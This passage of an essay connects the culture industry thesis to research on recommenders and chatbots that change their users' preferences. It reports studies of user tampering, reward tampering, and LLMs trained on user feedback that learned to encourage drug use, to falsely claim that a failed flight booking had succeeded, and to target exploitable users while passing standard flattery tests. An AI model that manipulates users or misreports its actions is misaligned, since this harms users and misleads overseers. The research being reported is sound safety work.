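Loyalty therefore grows faster when readers see articles that interest them, which produces covariate shift. Interest in a topic rises by a fixed amount each time an article on it appears, which produces concept shift. The main experiments set $\alpha_1$ to 0.03 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.003. After each update, the program rescales that reader type's interests to keep their overall size constant, so when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls.

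The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 of them at a time, with and without PBT, and repeated the comparison in 20 trials. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they started. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the service.

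Faster learning might explain some of this, since a recommender that has found a reader's favourite topic will show it more often and so increase her interest in it. But among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained with PBT caused more shift of both kinds when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive once PBT has revealed it.

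These results date from 2020 and come from tiny networks, so they help isolate a mechanism but don't estimate what any current service does. A bigger limitation is that Krueger and colleagues, as they acknowledge, built the shift into the simulation. A simulated reader's interest in a topic always rises when she sees it, and she can never tire of it. This is close to what Adorno claimed about plugging, but because the simulation assumes it, the experiment can show only that a change of training method increases the drift, not that exposure makes real people want more. The findings also held only when the initial mix of readers was fairly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

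*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical study from Facebook, makes a similar assumption, that users drift towards the categories a matrix factorisation system recommends to them. Simulation lets researchers isolate one mechanism and compare its effects with what would have happened without it, which is hard to do on a live platform. But according to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), many simulations consider only a few algorithms, rely on explicit ratings or never retrain the recommender on new data.

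### Removing the incentive does not remove the drift

In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to the drift when Krueger and colleagues combined it with PBT, and without PBT it mainly hindered learning. They had expected problems because the copies of the news service diverge over time, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation with 100 random starts and got a worse result for swapping. It slowed learning at first, so readers' interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, apparently by keeping them from fitting any one environment too closely, and interests ended up drifting further than without swapping. They add that each learner returns to the same environment after a full rotation, so swapping weakens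 the incentive but doesn't remove it.

Their own remedy has PBT score each recommender by how well it would have done if readers' interests had stayed as they were at the start, or had developed as they would under random recommendations. A recommender then gains no selection advantage by changing what people like, but still gets credit for building loyalty through good service. This reduced the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy. The method needs a baseline for readers' interests, which is easy to calculate in a simulation but much harder to find for real people.

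Even so, some drift remained. A random recommender also changed readers' interests, because in this simulation people come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes them more, since it shows the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if people's preferences are stable. By stable they mean that influence without an aim is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right places but survives careless handling.

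Horkheimer and Adorno's circle could therefore operate through a recommender with no incentive to change anyone. The incentive becomes important in user tampering.

### Performative prediction

Since 2020, a broader theory of predictions that affect their own accuracy has developed under the name performative prediction. The worry behind it is older than the culture industry thesis. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published.

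The modern theory applies this to models that make predictions about individuals. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that result from putting a model $\theta$ into use, and let $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ be the model's average error on data $\mathcal{D}$. If a company replaces its present model $\phi$ with $\theta$, the error of the new model on the data it will itself bring about is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

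The first term on the right is the new model's error under present conditions, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by changing people's behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. The two terms correspond to the two ways of improving a score that Krueger and colleagues describe.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. If the model's influence on people is small enough, and the error function is well behaved, repeated retraining settles at a stable point, where the model is the best available for the data it has produced. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, warn that a stable model need not be the best one overall. A company can check stability using its own data, but to know that the model is the best overall, it would have to know what data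 every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts the model. Similarly, a film studio that never makes odd films has no data on how its audiences would respond to them.

A learner can predict accurately and still change its own data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learner can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however the outcomes respond to them, but that these predictions can be the worst available at telling one case from another. Suppose a listener finishes a track with exactly the probability that the service predicts, because the service promotes tracks in line with its predictions. If it predicts 1/2, it is right on average but can't tell which plays she will finish any better than a coin toss could. Predictions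 of 1 and 0 would both be right every time. The service can therefore become perfectly accurate by promoting the track enough that she always finishes it, or so little that she never does, and its accuracy won't show whether she would have liked the track without the service's influence.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives grounds for more optimism. He assumes that the time people spend on a video depends partly on something the model cannot affect, such as the video's quality, and partly on the prediction itself, since the platform promotes videos with high predicted viewing times. If $s$ is the independent part and $b$ the strength of the feedback, each round of retraining turns the old prediction $f_t$ into

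$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1 + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a penalty on large predictions that the engineers choose. With a large enough penalty the predictions settle down however strong the feedback is. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, they also end up in proportion to the independent part, so the better videos still come out ahead.

But if feedback strength varies between videos, it can reverse their order, even when retraining settles down. Suppose there is no penalty, and one video has an independent part of 2 minutes and a feedback strength of 0.9, while another has 3 minutes and 0.5. The predictions settle at $s/(1-b)$, which is 20 minutes for the first video and 6 for the second. The first video is weaker on its own merits but ranks higher because it responds more to promotion. Adorno's case against plugging depended on something like this being true of songs.

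Hardt also shows how to separate promotion from appeal, which Adorno had no means of doing. If predictions for the first video start at 0 minutes, they rise to 2 and then 3.8. The second increase is 0.9 times the first, and that ratio is the strength of the feedback. Three successive models are therefore enough to work out both promotion and appeal, provided that neither changes in the meantime. A manufactured preference would violate this condition, because it would be a lasting change in what people want, caused by exposure.

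The simplest version of the theory also leaves out memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it assumes people respond to each model as if it were the first anyone had used. But a listener's taste in June may depend on everything she has heard since January. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers such cases by letting the data depend on the whole history of past models, and gives music platforms as an example. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) extends the concern to chatbots, examining how a language model can change which tasks its users attempt, both within a conversation and from one conversation to the next.

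*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds outside causes of drift to the theory. Their share in the data is given by a weight, which is 0 when the model causes all of the shift and 1 when it causes none. A streaming company would need to estimate that weight to know how far it had shaped its listeners' tastes. Hardt's comparison of successive models can't generally provide that estimate if the outside influences keep changing.

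## User tampering: recommenders that gain by changing their users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a social media algorithm trained to maximise clicks will learn to make its users more predictable by changing their preferences, because it can then choose items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Some readers doubt his claim that platforms already in use do this, but the mechanism can be studied separately. Such an algorithm gains from users who reliably click on something it offers. Predictability alone is not enough, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable.

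Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, named this mechanism, defined it formally and ran a first simulation of it. They studied recommenders meant to plan ahead, whereas Krueger and colleagues had mostly studied learners meant to be myopic.

### From a recommendation to a later click

They write the recommender's task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. The process includes the states $S$, actions $A$, rewards $R$ and discount factor $\gamma$ described earlier, as well as $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that showing article $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The state must include a record of how the user responded to recent recommendations, such as clicks by topic over the last hour and the last day. It may also include the time of day or what the user's friends are reading.

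This description leaves out the user's mind. Evans and Kasirzadeh imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform. Both have seen the same three articles on student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Something outside the recorded state must therefore affect the next click. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this $\theta$, which stands for the user's preferences, opinions and interests.

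They then draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph with squares for decisions, diamonds for rewards, circles for everything else, and arrows from causes to effects. Two of the routes from a recommendation $A_t$ to a reward are

$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}$$

On the first route, which is the one the designers want, the user clicks on the article, the click enters the record and the recommender receives its reward. On the second, the article changes her interests, her new interests affect how she responds to the next article, and the reward arrives one step later. A myopic learner trains only on $R_t$, so the second route doesn't affect its training.

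If a variable lies on a path from an agent's decision to its reward, the agent may be able to increase its reward by influencing that variable. Researchers call this an instrumental control incentive. The diagram shows only that the path exists. Evans and Kasirzadeh say that the agent has an instrumental goal if some particular change in the variable would also raise its expected reward. The agent then has the ability to influence the user and a reason to do so.

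Designers can't easily remove the second route, because what people read affects their interests whatever the software does. They could stop the recommender from recording how users respond, but then it couldn't learn how today's recommendation affects tomorrow's clicks, which was the reason for using reinforcement learning.

### Learnable and exploited

Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's $\theta$ at one or more steps. A sufficiently capable learner could then discover the tactic, though a given learner might not.

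The second definition concerns what a recommender has learned. Let $\pi$ be its policy, and let $\pi'$ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's later interests. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ choose different articles in some state.

The comparison is needed because the same recommendation can have an innocent or a manipulative explanation. Suppose a service shows a left-wing reader a right-wing article. If it is testing her taste, it would show her the article even if her taste could not change. If it would not show her the article in that case, its choice depends on the article's effect on her taste.

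The second definition covers a lot of harmless behaviour. A music service might stop repeating a song because the listener would get sick of it. If repetition had no effect on her, the service would keep playing the song, so by this definition it is exploiting user tampering when it stops. The same is true of a service that plays her unfamiliar music because she will enjoy it once she knows it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) objects to equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition has a similar weakness, because it doesn't separate good uses of a recommender's influence from bad ones.

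### Changing the user or changing the reward

User tampering resembles an older problem called reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the rule that scores it. Suppose a household robot learns what counts as a tidy room from its owner's answers, and earns reward according to its current estimate of her standard. It could ask leading questions until the estimate is so low that a messy room qualifies. Her real standard would not have changed, so the messy room would annoy her.

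Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that a recommender's user is part of its environment, not its reward function, even though she decides whether it gets a point. The reward function in their model is one point per click, and it never changes. The recommender changes how the environment responds to its actions, which they call transition tampering. Unlike the robot, the recommender has no fixed standard that it is getting wrong. By the end, the user really does want the articles, much as Horkheimer and Adorno's public "actually" favours the system.

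The distinction matters in practice because some remedies for reward tampering rely on the assumption that the quantity being protected has no direct effect on the next state. A user's interests do affect the next state, because they affect her clicks, which the recommender records. Evans and Kasirzadeh concluded that these remedies would not transfer to user tampering. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues treated reward tampering as a special case of a wider problem and dropped the assumption, so the objection does not apply to at least one family of remedies.

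### Three news sources and thirty recommendations

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Five kinds of user start with different probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
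| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recommender's only input is six counts: the number of items it has shown from each source and the number of clicks each source has received. The input doesn't identify the user. The recommender gets one point per click, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$.

Evans and Kasirzadeh add one rule by which recommendations change people. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, her probability of clicking on left-wing items becomes

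$$\theta^{L}_{t+1} = \min(p\,\theta^{L}_t,\ 0.75)$$

and right-wing users respond to left-wing items in the same way. The factor $p$ is random, between 1.01 and 1.10, and averages 1.055. Their general statement of the rule caps the probability at 1, but in the experiments they lowered the cap to 0.75 because a user who clicks on everything from her own side seemed unrealistic. They took the idea from research, including work by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

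They trained the recommender with the simple form of Q-learning because, unlike the neural-network versions used in industry, it provably converges towards the best policy. They then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. For the four partisan users, the recommender had learned a three-stage sequence. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing her with centrist and left-wing items. For the next quarter it showed her mostly right-wing items, although she was unlikely to click on them. In the second half it showed her mostly left-wing items, which she now clicked on more often than she would have at the start. With right-wing users, it followed the same sequence with left and right swapped. The same stages appeared with four new users not included in training, one of them an extreme left-wing user who began at 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05.

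The centrist user serves as a control. The rule doesn't apply to her, so the recommender could gain nothing by provoking her, and it recommended content in proportion to her original tastes. It had evidently learned which users it could change and in which direction.

For example, suppose the recommender has already identified its user as the strong-left one. If it shows her 30 left-wing items at a click rate of 0.4, the expected total is 12 clicks. Now suppose it starts with six right-wing items, which bring an expected 0.6 clicks, and each multiplies her left-wing click rate by 1.10, the most the simulation allows. That rate rises to $0.4 \times 1.1^6 \approx 0.71$, so 24 left-wing items then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of about 17.6.

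With the average factor of 1.055, six right-wing items raise the rate only to 0.55 and the total to 13.8. The recommender then does best with eleven right-wing items, which bring the total to about 14.8. If $p$ were always below about 1.026, provoking her would lose more clicks than it gained. Tampering therefore depends on how easily people change and how long the recommender has to benefit from the change.

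Evans and Kasirzadeh also tried a crude baseline policy that recommends at random for the first ten items and then sticks to whichever source has done best. It earned similar reward to the trained recommender. They find this worrying because training led to tampering in several repeated runs even though a much less manipulative policy was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that a company could give up the learned policy without losing many clicks. The baseline also manipulates users somewhat, since about three of its ten random items come from the side the user opposes, enough to raise a partisan's click rate by nearly a fifth on average.

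### A polarising effect put in by hand

The simulation polarises people because Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote a rule that makes it do so. They reply to this obvious objection that they were not trying to simulate polarisation accurately, and they call the rule a significant simplification. They wanted an environment that rewarded tampering, to see whether an ordinary learning algorithm would learn to tamper.

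That is a fair reply to the charge of circularity. Nobody programmed the three stages, and an algorithm that sees only counts of items and clicks had to discover that an action that lowered its reward now would raise it later. But, as with Krueger and colleagues' news service, the experiment supports only the conditional claim that if recommendations change people in a way that raises later engagement, a capable long-horizon learner can find and use the effect. The task was also tiny, with three actions and 30 steps, while a real service chooses among millions of items and gets much noisier feedback.

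Evans and Kasirzadeh argue more broadly that any recommender built entirely on reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. They reason that tampering is learnable because companies will always reward some form of engagement and use reinforcement learning to take account of later rewards. But these two premises guarantee only the route on the diagram. By Evans and Kasirzadeh's own definition, tampering is learnable only if changing users would also raise the reward, which depends on facts about people. Even if tampering is learnable, a recommender may not learn it.

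Under this rule, users turn against what they are shown and cling to their own side, whereas Adorno's listener comes to like the song she keeps hearing. Evans and Kasirzadeh suggest, but do not simulate, a case much closer to plugging. Posts about a singer might get unusually high engagement from her fans, so a recommender learns to show them to people with no interest in her, because some will become fans.

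Later simulations make different assumptions about people. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a thesis, simulates 100,000 users but deliberately rewards some recommenders for manipulating them. This makes it more relevant to misuse by a platform's owner than to incentives that nobody intended.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who can resist a platform's influence by using it less. A user might have an innate opinion of $-1$, firmly against a bill, while the platform keeps showing her articles at $+1$. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at a weighted average of the two, but it drifts back to $-1$ if she gradually uses the platform less. Evans and Kasirzadeh's users can't leave, so showing them a run of articles they dislike never drives them away. However, the newer model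 assumes that a user's original opinion survives and pulls her back, which someone worried about manufactured preferences would dispute.

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a language model. After each post, the model picks the user's new stance, given her earlier stance and her stubbornness. A post may reinforce the view she already holds, persuade her to change it, or harden her opposition to the post. Evans and Kasirzadeh allowed only the last of these responses. But the instructions to the language model describe all three, so the researchers still partly determine how users react.

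### Training that ignores the gain from changing people

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy for the simulated news service was to score recommenders as if readers' interests had developed without them. This is one use of a general method for handling what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is easy to harm by deliberate action and for which nobody can write a good reward. Political beliefs are an example. Designers could in principle reward a recommender for giving people the right beliefs, but there may be no acceptable ranking of beliefs, and few people would trust a company to write one. Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove any incentive for the recommender to influence beliefs.

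Let $U(a, Z)$ be the total reward from taking action $a$ when the delicate state develops as $Z$. An ordinary learner picks the action that maximises the first of these quantities, and a learner with a path-specific objective maximises the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_a)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

$Z_a$ is how the delicate state develops if the agent takes action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how it would have developed under some default action $\bar a$. The learner gets credit for everything its action achieves except rewards that come through changes to the user.

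In the illustration with the strong-left user, the designers might fix her click rate on left-wing items at 0.4 when scoring. Six right-wing items followed by 24 left-wing ones then score $0.6 + 9.6 = 10.2$, less than the 12 for showing only left-wing items. Provoking her no longer raises the recommender's score, and the designers don't have to decide how left-wing she ought to be.

Unlike a penalty on preference shift, the method doesn't try to keep people as they are. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point, and a short one earns 10 but has a person standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river anyway, say after a random move by the agent, it takes the short path,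 because its objective allows it to respond to changes it did not aim to cause. A recommender of this kind could likewise adapt to a listener whose taste had changed.

The first drawback is lower reward. The well-behaved agent earns 1 point instead of 10, and the recommender in the illustration loses between about 3 and 6 clicks in 30, depending on how easily the user changes. Farquhar and colleagues don't regard the low score as a fault, since the reward never captured everything the designers cared about. A company paid by the click may disagree. Still, the method adds an option to Evans and Kasirzadeh's choice between unsafe and unviable, because the company can keep rewarding engagement and discount only the part it gains by changing people.

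Besides a baseline, the method needs a causal graph of the user and at least partial observation of her beliefs or interests. Experiments alone aren't enough for more than one step, because the calculation requires a user whose history reflects one recommendation and whose interests reflect another, and no such user exists. The designers also have to decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which is an ethical question. Users may still drift, as the readers in the news simulation did.

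### Chat models trained on their users' approval

Since 2024 researchers have found related behaviour in chatbots, whose makers can train them on users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. In each round the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained it on the best and worst conversations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users to abuse drugs if they wanted encouragement, and telling others that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed.

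Williams and colleagues also tested therapy-like conversations in which only 2 percent of users were likely to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character, giving them harmful advice and everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender similarly left the centrist alone, but this model had to infer from ordinary text which users it could exploit.

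Much of this is not user tampering in the strict sense. A simulated user who rewards encouragement in a one-reply conversation has the same preferences before and after. In the closest case, simulated users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the model talks them into it, they have a good experience and rate its later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Its reply changes the user, and the changed user gives more reward, as on the second route through the causal diagram. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, and the conversations were only two steps long. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. They therefore did not test the long horizons that worried Evans and Kasirzadeh.

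The researchers' attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they were up to three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations often helped, but in the flight-booking task it taught the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly, by talking them out of the trip instead of lying about the booking.

Companies have since reported results from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies. In a randomised test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained most strongly to attract hearts received 28 percent more of them, but this was a rise from only about 0.1 to 0.128 percent of replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent.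 It also became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent.

The assistant raised its score, and the test did not show that it changed what anyone wanted. Training reinforces whatever raises the score most easily, and it is much easier to exploit an accidental link between hearts and farewells than to change a user's character. Han and colleagues also note that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the assistant, can be much harder to model, which is some reason to expect tampering over months to be hard to learn.

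OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing the update within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial liked it. Because the company had been training the model to win approval, the users' approval was poor evidence that the model was better.

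To count as tampering, flattery would also have to change the people who receive it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides some evidence that it does. The study found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than other people did, and that flattery raised users' trust in the model. Someone who trusts a chatbot more may use it more and rate it higher, so the system would gain from having changed its user, though no one has shown that any company's training exploits this.

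In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs up than average. The data are observational and mostly measure the potential for harm. In a few cases, though, they found that users had sent personal messages written by Claude and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own, and a rating given when the draft arrived could not have reflected that regret.

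## The opposing view: what audiences want comes first

Economists were arguing about manufactured wants long before recommender systems existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argues, without using critical theory, that as a society grows richer, production creates more and more of the wants it satisfies. This can happen passively, when people want what their neighbours have bought, or actively, through advertising and salesmanship.

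Galbraith disputes economists' argument that ever higher output is justified because people urgently want the goods. He thinks the argument fails if the output produced the wants. He compares its supporters to someone who keeps collecting money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians to fill them. His view is close to Horkheimer and Adorno's idea of retroactive need, but he draws the milder conclusion that people may be no better off with more goods.

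### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist and defender of free markets, thought that wants could be important even if they were learned. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) accepts almost all of Galbraith's premise. He says that probably only food, shelter and sex are innate wants, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. If learned wants are unimportant, then so is literature, and teaching children to enjoy poetry is a waste of time.

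Galbraith and Hayek seem to disagree about what a want is. Galbraith imagines a man whom demons afflict each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. If the man bred the demons himself, he might do as well with fewer demons as with more squash. Such a want is a discomfort, and someone who creates and then satisfies it is no better off than before. For Hayek, cultural goods produce feelings that people would otherwise never have known, so a person who acquires a taste for Trollope and then reads him has gained something. Each description fits some wants, and Hayek's fits the listener with her slow electronic tracks rather well.

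Hayek also denies that producers control what people want. All producers try to, but they compete with one another, and their uncoordinated efforts are only one part of a consumer's surroundings. Even someone under pressure from a single producer would soon learn more from the example of other people. He concedes that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

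Horkheimer and Adorno would answer that producers can push the same way without coordinating. If fifty publishers copy last year's hit, a listener can choose freely, but only among fifty similar songs. A recommender also comes closer than any 1950s advertiser to the case Hayek thought impossible. It chooses among competing producers' goods for one person, records her response and chooses again. It still doesn't determine her wants, since she has friends and other services, but it can partly manufacture a preference. Hayek's argument therefore refutes the inference that a want is worthless because of its origin, but not the claim about where wants come from, which he shares.

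### Changed demand, unchanged tastes

Stigler and Becker name Galbraith as their opponent and reject the premise that Hayek had granted. They argue that advertising need not change tastes at all. As in their account of music, people don't want a product for itself but for something they produce with it, such as prestige from jewellery. In a simplified form of their model, a quantity $x$ of the product yields a quantity $Z$ of what the consumer is really after:

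$$Z = g(A, E)\,x, \qquad \pi_Z = \frac{p_x}{g(A, E)}$$

Here $A$ is advertising, $E$ is the consumer's education and skill, $p_x$ is the price of the product and $\pi_Z$ is the effective price of $Z$. Suppose a record costs a dollar and a listener expects two evenings of pleasure from it, at 50 cents each. After an advertising campaign she expects four, at 25 cents each. She buys more records, although she values an evening's pleasure the same as before.

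The model has consequences that the idea of "changed tastes" would not suggest. For example, advertising can be more profitable for a firm when its customers have many other ways to get what they want, whereas in the usual theory a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no reason to advertise. Stigler and Becker similarly treat fashion as a means of producing social distinction. When other people keep up with the latest fashion, a person's own standing falls, and she has to keep up too in order to restore it. She might learn a hit song for that reason, even if she doesn't care for the tune.

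But in this model, advertising works whether or not the consumer's new belief is correct. If the record gives her only two evenings after all, the advertiser has deceived her, yet Stigler and Becker would still say that her tastes were stable and the price had fallen. Some free-market economists also dislike this approach. In a 2001 article for Mises Daily, Gene Callahan objected that Stigler and Becker define changes of taste out of existence by relabelling them as changes in "consumption capital".

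As with the streaming service, the seller has helped cause the demand whichever label is used. Still, Stigler and Becker identify a gap in Galbraith's and Adorno's evidence. Higher demand after a campaign could come from a new belief or a new taste. If the listener learns that the advertisement was false, demand based on the belief should collapse, while demand based on a new taste should not. Laboratory tests of repeated exposure give participants no claims to believe, so they can provide evidence on whether tastes change.

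### What audiences do with what they get

Meanwhile, sociologists had begun asking audiences what influenced them. Paul Lazarsfeld, who had directed the radio project that employed Adorno, published *Personal Influence* with Elihu Katz in 1955. Their interviewers had questioned about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about recent decisions on household goods, fashion, films and public affairs. In many of these decisions, other people had more influence than the mass media. Katz and Lazarsfeld proposed a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from the media to attentive "opinion leaders", and from them to their friends. They found opinion leaders at every social level. If this is right, Adorno's listener in Ohio may have come to like the ballad because her sister hummed it.

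The sister probably heard it on the radio, though, so the two-step flow makes plugging less direct but doesn't remove it. In 1978 the sociologist Todd Gitlin made a broader criticism, that Katz and Lazarsfeld had measured only short-term changes of mind among the options already available. When a woman switches coffee brands on a friend's advice, her choice shows how brands win customers from one another, but not why the shop stocks those brands or why she wants any of them. Katz and Lazarsfeld's findings do rule out the idea that radio influences each listener in isolation, which is close to Adorno's account of plugging.

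Researchers in the "uses and gratifications" school, which Katz helped to found, ask what people do with the media instead of what the media do to people. In an early example from the 1940s, Herta Herzog interviewed women who listened to daytime radio serials, and they said the serials gave them emotional release, wishful thinking and advice on dealing with their own families. A 1945 strike by New York newspaper deliverymen came close to testing Horkheimer and Adorno's prediction that people would hardly miss the cinemas. Bernard Berelson interviewed readers during the strike and found that they did miss their newspapers. But many missed the habit of reading more than any particular news, much as the housewife Horkheimer and Adorno describe went to the cinema for a few hours in the dark.

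These studies suggest that people bring needs to the media, such as relief, company and advice. Horkheimer and Adorno had already admitted that amusement is older than the industry. They could reply that people have a general need for relief, but that the producers of a particular serial gave them the wish for another episode. People may also explain their habits in terms they have learned from the programmes and advertisements. The thesis is still defensible as a claim about the form people's needs take, but not as a claim that the industry created those needs from nothing.

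Even audiences that accept whatever they are offered may not interpret it as its makers intended. Stuart Hall, a British cultural theorist, argued in a 1973 paper on television that viewers can accept a programme's message, adapt it to their own situation or oppose it. For example, a worker might agree with a news report that the national interest requires wage restraint and still strike for better pay. Janice Radway, in *Reading the Romance* (1984), interviewed a group of romance readers who relied on one bookseller's advice to avoid novels they would hate. They valued reading itself partly because it gave them time away from the demands of husbands and children.

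Neither Hall nor Radway concluded that audiences are in charge. Hall thought that programme-makers set limits on how viewers could interpret a programme. Radway traced the boom in romances partly to changes in how publishers produced and distributed them, and she worried that reading relieved a discontent that might otherwise have led women to ask for changes at home. Interpretation also differs from demand. A reader who finds her own meaning in a romance still buys the next one, and the publisher sees only the purchase. Hall and Radway give good reason not to infer people's beliefs from what they consume, but they leave open why people want to consume it.

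### Matching people or changing them

Russell claims that social media algorithms already profit by changing their users. A practical objection is that changing what someone wants is hard, while finding something she already wants is comparatively easy. The gains from changing people's tastes may be too small for an algorithm to detect next to the gains from matching the tastes they have, especially in noisy data. Suppose that better matching immediately raises a click rate from 1 to 1.2 percent, while a slow change in tastes eventually raises it from 1 to 1.02 percent. The second effect is a tenth the size of the first, so the algorithm needs roughly a hundred times as much data to detect it. Some apparent changes in taste may also be discoveries of tastes people already had, as in the celeriac example.

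*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gains from matching users with titles on Netflix. It analyses 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about 2 million users in the United States, who could choose from some 7,000 titles. Netflix employed all the researchers except Aridor, whom it paid as a contractor. In their model, a user watches at most one title a day. A title's appeal to her depends on how well it fits her preferences, which the researchers infer from what she has already watched, and it rises if Netflix recommends the title. To separate these two effects, the researchers use random variation that Netflix adds to its recommendations to learn from how users respond.

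Zielnicki and colleagues then checked the model against a five-week randomised experiment that made some categories of title more prominent and others less so, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. They used it to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler:

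| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Concentration here is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when people collectively watch fewer titles. The current system keeps viewing almost as varied as random recommendations would, and produces far more engagement.

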